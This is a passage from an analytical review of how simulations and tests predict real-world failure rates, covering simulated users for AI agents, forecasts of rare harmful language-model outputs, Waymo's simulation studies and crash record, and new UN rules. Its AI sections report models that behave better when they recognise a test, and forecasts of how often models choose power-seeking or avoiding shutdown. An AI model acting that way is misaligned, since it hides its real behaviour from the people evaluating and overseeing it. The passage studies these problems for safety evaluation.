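The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error was also larger for AAVE speakers, at 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7. A correction based on the average customer would therefore still be wrong for both groups.

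Developers who rely on simulated users can also misjudge why an agent fails. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. With people, the usual cause was that the customer had misunderstood, left out or only partly done something. A developer who saw only the failures with simulated users would probably put too little work into helping the agent deal with confused customers.

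The difference was much larger in medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible causes and decide whether to seek care. When three language models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who used search engines or their own knowledge. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information.

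Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with simulated patients. The simulated patients got better results than real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated, so the simulation would not have revealed where people had trouble. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but only tests with people could confirm that this closes the gap.

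In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found the same cooperativeness in simulated users who asked for help with travel planning, cooking, choosing gifts and learning new skills. The simulated users gave only positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for the 146 human participants, and promised to follow the advice in 96%, compared with 14%. People talked to models from several companies and the simulated users only to OpenAI's, which could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

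Engineers could correct these simulated success rates with a few hundred human conversations, using the same paired calculations as for robot arms. The failures are common enough to count in a sample of that size, but rare failures need another method.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Widely used language models answer billions of queries a day, so a failure that happens once in a billion queries can happen every day. Most such failures are harmless, but a developer may want to know whether any answer will contain instructions for making a dangerous chemical. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this from a few hundred or a thousand test queries.

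The method uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for each possible next word before picking one at random. Developers can use them to calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was, even if the model never gave it. A road test doesn't provide the equivalent information for a car, which would be the exact chance that a safe drive could have ended in a crash.

The forecast has four steps:

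1. For each test query, calculate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.63, 10⁻⁴ has −2.22, and one half has 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high. Extreme value theory predicts an approximately straight line for the highest scores under fairly general conditions.
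4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, and convert this back to a probability, Q(n). This is the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

If the line is ln(share) = d − cψ, then setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = (ln n + d)/c. The forecast is therefore

−ln Q(n) = K n^(−1/c), with K = e^(−d/c).

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. If the fitted line gives Q(n) = 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. It shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, so it would be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries.

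| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 0.065 |

Among a million queries, at least one would probably produce the harmful answer about once in 15 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to the test data. If the value for 1,000 queries were 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for a million would be less than a fifth as high.

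The highest probability isn't the only source of risk. If each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A million queries, each with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, would have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, although each query alone is very unlikely to produce one. Jones and colleagues estimate this combined probability by drawing elicitation probabilities from the test data and from the extended line.

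To measure the error, they had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for much larger ones. They also tried fitting a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast was wrong.

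| Quantity | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |

For the highest probability, 72% of the forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the true value. 34% of the line's forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from the normal distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer might rely on one when deciding to release the model.

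Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can word a harmful answer in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off in multiple-choice questions. When no test had shown a probability above one half, the average error was 0.14.

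These forecasts are estimates, not upper bounds. After 1,000 random queries without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 270 failures in 90,000 queries. The forecast can be far lower because it assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. A kind of failure that is absent from the test data can make the forecast much too low, as it can when extrapolating from near misses to collisions. The experiments covered increases of up to a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is an increase by a factor of a million.

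The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. If one real query in 10,000 came from a skilled attacker who succeeds 1% of the time, this would add one failure per million queries, or 1,000 a day for a model that answers a billion queries a day. A random sample of 1,000 queries would have only about a 10% chance of including one from an attacker. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, but they acknowledge that attackers can adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. They didn't test how accurate the forecasts remain when the queries change.

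### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a car's tyres grip a test track the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. The model receives the whole test as text, which can contain signs such as an implausible company or an unusually tidy request. If the model behaves better when it notices these signs, the measured failure rate will be too low, even if the queries cover all the right subjects. According to OpenAI, such recognition has already affected the results of tests for harmful behaviour, and models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable.

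The effect on a bound can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share s of n randomly chosen tests and always behaves safely in those. Only the other n(1 − s) tests then provide evidence about how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test. If none of them contains a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in such cases is

3/[n(1 − s)].

If the model recognises none of the 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%. If it recognises 99% of them, only 30 are left and the bound is 10%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

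Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that handwritten test prompts can be easy to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) therefore uses recorded conversations. Before release, the new model answers requests that real people sent to earlier models, and researchers count how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

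The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests. If these labels accurately reflect what the model recognises, 3,000 simulated conversations without a failure would bound the failure probability at 0.105%, almost the same as if the model recognised none of them as tests. The same number of traditional tests would hardly bound the probability of failure in ordinary use.

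Similar averages don't rule out a difference in the few conversations where the model has an opportunity to do serious harm. If these are one conversation in 1,000, and the model recognises the simulation only in them, the overall share changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the difference between 5.1% and 5.4%. Agents that use tools may find more signs of a test. One reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that tool errors lead models to write in their reasoning that they may be in a test.

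Recorded conversations also have the same weakness as log replay in traffic, because the people in them can't respond to what the new model writes. The number of conversations also limits how tightly they can bound the probability of rare failures. If one model went through all 1.3 million without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per conversation, which would allow 2,300 failures in a billion conversations.

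Unlike most tests, this one produces a prediction that the developer can check after release by making the same measurement on new conversations. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was. A method with no advantage would do at least this well about one time in nine. The Daily Pac describes the results across all kinds of misbehaviour as more mixed, especially compared with assuming that the old rate would continue.

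## What vehicles in service reveal about earlier simulation

A developer of driverless cars could predict a failure rate before release and compare it with the rate observed afterwards, as OpenAI did for its language models. Waymo comes closest to publishing the data this requires. It released simulation studies in 2020 and 2021, when its driverless taxis ran only in part of the Phoenix area, and it now publishes the crash record of its fleet, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

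### What would have happened without the safety driver

In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator behind the wheel. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used simulation to estimate what would have happened if the operators had never taken over. For each takeover, they worked as follows:

1. They ran the car's software onward from the moment of the takeover, using the recorded sensor data, to find the path the car would have followed.
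2. They checked whether this path overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movement with the output of a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. This removes the false collisions that log replay produces.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated how severe the impact would have been.

Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, including very minor ones. They also included 65,000 driverless miles, which produced one of the actual collisions.

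| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

The operators had apparently prevented most crossing and turning collisions, but they could do little about drivers who hit their cars from behind. The actual collisions alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of how a driverless car crashes.

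The number of simulated collisions depends on the model of other people, which gave one fixed response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a distracted driver could have turned a harmless takeover into a collision. In simulation, 27 takeovers led to contact and more than 99.9% did not, so there must have been over 27,000 takeovers. If the simulation was wrong about one in 1,000 of the harmless ones, it missed another 27 collisions. The simulation could also have been too pessimistic. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way at night, and the researchers assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react. The simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph.

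None of the 47 contacts was severe enough to make serious injuries likely. Schwall and colleagues note that 6.1 million miles is too little driving to say much about how often severe crashes happen.

### Fatal crashes with a different driver

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) studies severe crashes by simulating past fatal ones. The researchers identified all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a city in Waymo's service area. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers excluded crashes with missing records, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and vehicles unlike Waymo's, which left 72 crashes. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

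Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so if it replaced a speeding driver, it might reach the junction a few seconds later and miss the other car by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted its starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The simulated other driver never reacted, even if the real one had braked. The researchers ran each simulation five times and used the worst result.

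In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the driver who first did something unexpected, such as running a red light. It avoided all 52 crashes. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react to the initiator. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The remaining three were unchanged, and in each, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

The 52 successes show that the software didn't repeat the human drivers' mistakes, but a driverless car can also make mistakes that no human driver in Chandler ever made. Scanlon and colleagues agree that it may fail in different ways than a person would, and they leave those failures to other tests.

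Assuming that the other driver never reacts is usually cautious, because real drivers often brake, but it also makes the other car easy to predict. In one simulation, the Waymo car avoided an oncoming vehicle by moving to the right within its lane. A real driver who swerved at the last moment might have moved into the same space. The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the sensors' view, and the simulated sensors always performed at their average level.

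Waymo checks parts of its simulator in other ways. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), closed-course tests confirm that the real car brakes like the simulated one. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of over 13,000 simulated scenarios, which engineers compared with the simulated collisions after takeovers to see whether the set covered what happens on the road. These checks can reveal wrong braking distances and missing scenarios, but they don't measure the discrepancy rate.

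### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets in five areas with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table gives the counts implied by its published percentages. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in charts, so the intervals here come from an exact calculation on those counts and treat the human figure as certain.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
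|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers adjusted it for the parts of each city where the cars drive most, and published the method in peer-reviewed journals. They also raised the benchmark's count of injury crashes because, by a national estimate, 32% are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

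The total also depends heavily on San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The San Francisco Bay Area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but over half of the crashes expected with human drivers. Without the Bay Area, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. In Los Angeles alone, the reduction is 65%.

Critics can also object that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with claims for newer human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for the newer cars. These reductions were only slightly smaller than those in the comparison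 with all cars. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The results therefore can't be applied to country roads, or to snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates.

None of these objections comes close to explaining the whole reduction. But they make the size of the benefit less certain than the narrow intervals suggest, because the intervals cover only chance variation in the number of crashes.

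### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the fatal crash rate of American drivers since 2014 as about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles.

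The most severe category contains three crashes, of which anywhere from none to all three could have been fatal. The table shows the 95% upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate in each case.

| Fatal crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the bound would only just reach the lower end of the human range. The mileage therefore rules out a fatal crash rate several times the human rate, but it can't show that Waymo's is lower. This assumes the category is complete, but Waymo leaves out a crash when it can't obtain the police report in time.

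The national rate is also an imperfect standard. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts a fatal crash between two cars once, whereas Waymo's method would count both cars.

The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 500 million miles in a little over a year. If it had had one fatal crash by then, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 0.95 per 100 million miles, below the human rate. Measuring the fatal crash rate to within 20%, the standard that Kalra and Paddock used, would take more than 40 years. The 183 injury crashes already determine the injury crash rate to within about 15%.

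In the meantime, Waymo cites the 2021 simulation as evidence about deaths, so its public argument about them still relies partly on 72 reconstructed crashes and on software from February 2021.

### Forecasts and outcomes

No published study appears to compare a driverless fleet's observed crash rate with a simulated forecast fixed before the fleet's release. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) makes a related comparison, but it tests the simulation against an existing baseline rather than crashes that happened afterwards. It models variation in driving with a distribution that makes extreme behaviour more common than a normal distribution does. In simulation, this gave a crash rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, which was not significantly different from the baseline, while the normal distribution gave a rate that was much too low.

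Waymo's publications allow two rough comparisons. The first uses the 2020 report, in which eight contacts deployed an airbag or probably would have. That is 1.3 per million miles, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.6. In driverless service in Phoenix, the rate up to June 2026 was 0.30 per million miles. The earlier rate was about four times as high, and close to the current benchmark of 1.32 for human drivers there.

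The software may have improved fourfold, the simulation may have produced too many collisions, or both. Schwall and colleagues used the 2019 software and said that their results did not represent later versions. To separate these explanations, Waymo would have needed a long driverless record with the 2019 software. The report covered only 65,000 driverless miles, with one crash that deployed an airbag, which is far too little evidence.

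The second comparison is between crash types. The middle column of the table combines the initiator and responder simulations from 2021, and the last column gives the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo has since reported.

| Type of crash | Fatal crashes avoided in simulation | Reduction in injury crashes in service |
|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 96% |
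| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 48% |

The pattern is similar. In simulation, the Waymo car never ran into the vehicle ahead, but it couldn't prevent others from hitting it from behind. The human benchmark counts both vehicles in a rear-end crash, so a car that never hit anyone from behind, but was hit as often as any other car, would have half as many of these crashes as a human driver. The observed reduction in the last row, 48%, is very close to that.

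The agreement is only weak support for the simulator, because anyone could have predicted the pattern without one. A car that obeys traffic lights, stays in its lane and never gets distracted should have few crashes at junctions and still get hit while waiting at them. The simulated crashes were all fatal, while most of those in service caused lesser injuries. The simulated column can show only the old crashes that the software prevents, while the reductions measured in service also account for any new crashes that it causes.

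A proper test would need a developer to publish a forecast of a particular software version's crash rate, with an uncertainty interval, before that version went into service. Common types of crash could then quickly expose a bad forecast. If the developer predicted ten airbag crashes over a given distance and the fleet had 25, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance. A forecast of one fatal crash per billion miles would be harder to disprove, because the fleet would probably have no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles even if the true rate were twice the forecast.

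### Records from other operators and from aircraft

American rules require every operator of driverless cars to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but few operators publish mileage in as much detail as Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses the reports from all operators to compare the mix of crash types with the mix for human drivers. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, but it can't measure crash rates, as the paper acknowledges.

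Waymo's cars have about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as would be expected with human drivers. But these crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected with human drivers, so the shares alone could wrongly suggest that its cars are unusually prone to them. Other researchers have obtained enough mileage data in San Francisco to compare crash rates for driverless Waymo cars, driverless cars from its former competitor Cruise, supervised test cars and Uber drivers. Such a comparison can show which fleet crashed less, but checking a simulator also requires the operator's earlier forecast.

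Aviation has a clearer example of service records correcting a simulation. Researchers used radar recordings to measure how pilots respond to the collision-avoidance system TCAS, then put those responses into their simulations. Mid-air collisions are far too rare to count, but the recordings were still useful because researchers could use them to test one assumption, that pilots follow the system's advice promptly.

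### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that Waymo says generates floods and other rare scenes for testing its software. The announcement included no published validation, so outsiders can't tell whether, for instance, the simulated car behaves in deep water as a real one would.

Two months later, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The Washington Times (2026) adds that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away, injuring nobody. That day, Waymo restricted driving in places and at times with a higher risk of flooding. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles, and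 was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

The car's sensors had detected the water, so the mistake was in what the software did next. The report contains nothing about simulation, and several explanations fit the facts. Waymo may never have simulated a flood on a faster road. It may have simulated one in which the car got through water that would carry away a real car, which is the kind of discrepancy that paired tests measure. Or the simulation may have been accurate, and the engineers may have accepted slowing down as an adequate response. The remedy would be new scenarios in the first case, better physics in the second and a different definition of failure in the third.

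The 2021 study could not have revealed the problem, because every crash in it with a recorded road condition happened on a dry road. Ordinary test driving would probably have missed it too. The fleet had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March. If this was the only such event, a test programme of 6.1 million miles would have had less than a 3% chance of including one. But once someone had thought of the scenario, a simulator running the car's real software might have shown in a single run that the car didn't stop.

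The recall of June 2026 involved a more ordinary hazard, freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered these zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

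Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June, and the new version recognises construction zones better and slows down when the car may be in one. The report describes no collisions. Any that had happened would not appear in Waymo's published crash rates, which exclude freeways.

Closed lanes and school buses are common, unlike floods on fast roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall over Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. These failures show that Waymo's testing before release, including its simulations, did not lead it to remove every dangerous behaviour in fairly common situations. They don't show that its simulator gives the wrong average crash rate, because a car can have far fewer injury crashes than human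 drivers and still make a mistake at a closed ramp that almost no person would make.

The dates also matter for any calculation based on mileage. Five of the 13 construction-zone events happened on one day and seven on another. All the cars had much the same software, so if one car mishandled a closure, the next was likely to do the same. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but a hundred cars passing the same cones provide little more evidence than one. If a fleet drives 300 million miles and passes 3,000 different roadworks without entering any, then by the rule of three it could still fail at up to one in 1,000 new roadworks, however many cars passed each of the old ones.

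## How regulators judge simulation evidence

Regulators have to decide whether to license a new driverless car before it has a service record, so they must judge the manufacturer's tests and simulations. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for this decision. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and are at least as safe as a competent human driver.

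The rules come as two texts because countries license vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, as in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also apply in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a type-approval authority reviews the evidence under the UN Regulation, and a designated assessor reviews it under the Global Technical Regulation.

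### When the rules take effect

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote. The United Nations' formal notice (2026) gives a later date for Regulation 185. On 30 July 2026, the notice opened a six-month period in which the countries that belong to the underlying treaty can object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the Regulation will enter into force when the period ends, around 30 January 2027.

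The Global Technical Regulation has no direct legal force in any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, and gives written reasons if it decides not to. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027.

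### What makes a simulator credible

Regulators use "toolchain" to mean the programs that simulate the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic around it. UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by the simulation software vendor rFpro, reports that the draft global rules required manufacturers to describe each toolchain's scope, limitations and assumptions. A June 2026 amendment proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), contains a paragraph on documenting scope and limitations.

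The European Union's regulation of 2022 on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, also includes criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. As first published, it had an annex that divides the assessment into several parts:

- **Management.** The manufacturer keeps track of the toolchain's versions and data, and shows that the people who use it have the necessary experience.
- **Scope.** It describes what the toolchain can simulate, and with what assumptions and limits.
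- **Verification.** It checks that the programs solve their own equations correctly, estimates the numerical errors, and finds out which inputs affect the results most.
- **Validation.** It compares simulated results with physical tests and justifies how close the agreement has to be.
- **Uncertainty.** It estimates how errors in the data, the parameters and the structure of the models affect the results, and adds a safety margin where necessary.

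Verification alone can't show that a simulator is realistic. A program can solve its equations perfectly while using the wrong braking rate, and only validation would reveal that error.

### Combining the tests in a safety case

The manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is not unreasonable. A claim about pedestrians, for example, might depend on simulated crossings, track tests with dummies and records from supervised driving on public roads. Each claim applies only within the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive.

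Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185 as requiring assessors to check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together provide enough coverage. Coverage means how fully the tests represent the situations the car may meet. The manufacturer must explain how it measures coverage and what target it set. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in adding that miles driven are not evidence under the Regulation, because road tests are one of the three sources of evidence assessors consider.

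High coverage also doesn't imply a low failure probability. Suppose a manufacturer divides rain, speed, lighting and type of road user into five levels each, making 625 combinations. If the car passes one test of each, the manufacturer can report 100% coverage. But even if all the combinations are equally common and the tests are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure probability of about 0.5%, or one failure in 200 scenarios.

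An authority doesn't have to accept the manufacturer's choice of tests. Under the draft described by Sidley, it may ask for demonstrations, audits or additional testing. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission proposal to explain how assessors choose confirmatory tests. Under the proposal, assessors may start from the claims in the safety case, and may use simulation if the test is within the toolchain's capability. The standards organisation SAE proposed letting assessors request evidence on situations the manufacturer had left out and vary the conditions of earlier tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

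A few dozen such tests can expose a weak argument or an unrealistic simulator, but they can't measure a rare failure rate.

### No required failure rate

The UN rules set no numerical failure probability. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley also found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global text. One of that text's general requirements is that the driving behaviour of the automated driving system "shall not cause a collision". Like RSS, this requirement covers only collisions that the car causes.

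The comparison with a competent human driver doesn't give a number either unless someone specifies the driver, the roads and the kinds of crash. In the Waymo data, the human rate of injury crashes was more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

The European regulation comes closer to a numerical target. As published in 2022, its annex gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion and allows manufacturers to justify other measures. That rate is about a third of the death rate for human driving implied by Kalra and Paddock's figures at 30 miles per hour. Demonstrating it by road testing would take 30 million hours without a death, so before release manufacturers can use the figure mainly to set targets for their other evidence.

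Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the aircraft is stricter, but aviation authorities don't normally ask for a failure probability for the software itself. They judge software largely by whether the manufacturer followed a development process whose strictness depends on how serious a failure would be.

### A collision rate in heavy rain

The following example of this process uses invented numbers. A manufacturer wants approval for a driverless taxi that drives at up to 15 m/s in a city, including in heavy rain. Its simulator gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour in heavy rain, and the manufacturer claims in its safety case that the real rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour.

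The manufacturer first states what the simulator covers. The simulator models weaker grip and the effect of raindrops on cameras and lidar, but not the spray behind lorries. The simulated rate therefore doesn't apply to driving behind lorries. The manufacturer has to test that separately or keep the taxi from following them in heavy rain.

Next, the manufacturer verifies the code. A car braking from 15 m/s at 4 m/s² should stop in 28.1 metres. A simple program that moves the car in steps of 0.05 seconds, using its speed at the start of each step, gives 28.5 metres. Halving the step gives 28.3 metres. The error also halves, as it should for this method, so the manufacturer can make it negligible with a small enough step.

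Validation on a wet track shows a larger problem. The real taxi brakes at 3.5 to 4.5 m/s², and at the lower rate it needs another four metres to stop. The manufacturer reruns the simulation with the weaker braking and gets 6 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, which is still below its claimed limit.

It also runs 300 paired tests with artificial rain and dummy pedestrians. The real taxi never hits a dummy that the simulated taxi avoids. By the rule of three, this could still happen in up to 1% of such encounters. If the taxi has one comparable encounter per hour of heavy rain, the tests alone can't rule out 0.01 extra collisions per hour, which is 1,000 times the claimed limit. The tests are good evidence that the simulator isn't badly wrong, but the manufacturer needs other arguments to justify a figure as low as 10⁻⁵.

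The assessor then notices that none of the simulated pedestrians carries an umbrella, which can hide a person's head and shoulders from a camera. The manufacturer adds umbrellas to the simulation, and the assessor asks to see some of the new scenarios repeated on the track. If the real taxi detects people with umbrellas much later than the simulated one does, the manufacturer has to correct the sensor model and recalculate the collision rate.

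After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor the taxis, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authority. Suppose it operates 1,000 taxis for ten hours a day and it rains heavily during 1% of those hours, or 36,500 hours a year. The chance of three or more collisions in heavy rain during the first year is 0.6% at the claimed limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 71% if the true rate is ten times higher. Monitoring would therefore probably expose a tenfold error within a year or two, although taxis in the same storm may fail together, which makes the calculation less reliable.

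Confirming the claim would take much longer, about eight years, because the fleet would need to drive 300,000 hours in heavy rain without a collision. The manufacturer would probably update the software many times in that period.

Near misses could provide an earlier warning. The European Commission tested several indicators on recordings of drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An indicator based on the distance to the vehicle ahead rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time. For time to collision, the figure was 83.2%. Normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most warnings would probably be false alarms. An increase in warnings during rain would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't give the collision rate.

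### Credible tools and predictive success

The main argument against a fixed number is that manufacturers could only show they meet it before release by relying on a simulator, which the authority would then have to assess anyway. A fixed number could also encourage manufacturers to choose favourable assumptions, like the slightly weaker gusts that made the drone in the earlier example look much safer.

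Leaving out detailed tests also lets the same rules cover different vehicles and technologies. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators told NHTSA that it supported the draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026).

The disadvantage is that authorities may disagree about what risk is unreasonable. Regulation 185 belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient decision in one country can affect road safety in others. A shared numerical limit would make such differences easier to see, even if nobody could directly verify that a system met it.

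A more basic objection is that a manufacturer can follow every step of a credibility assessment and still get the failure rate wrong. In the rain example, the manufacturer documented the simulator's limits, checked the code, compared braking distances and allowed for uncertainty. But the real collision rate could still be ten times the simulated one if the taxi sometimes failed to detect pedestrians in a way that none of the tests reproduced.

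The objection is less convincing for quantities that engineers can measure repeatedly. Comparing predicted and real braking distances directly tests predictive success, and a simulator that fails this test shouldn't count as credible. For rare collisions, engineers can't make the comparison until the cars are in service. Sidley describes a manufacturer's duty to revise its view of the hazards using what it learns from monitoring, but doesn't mention a duty to compare the results with a forecast fixed before approval.

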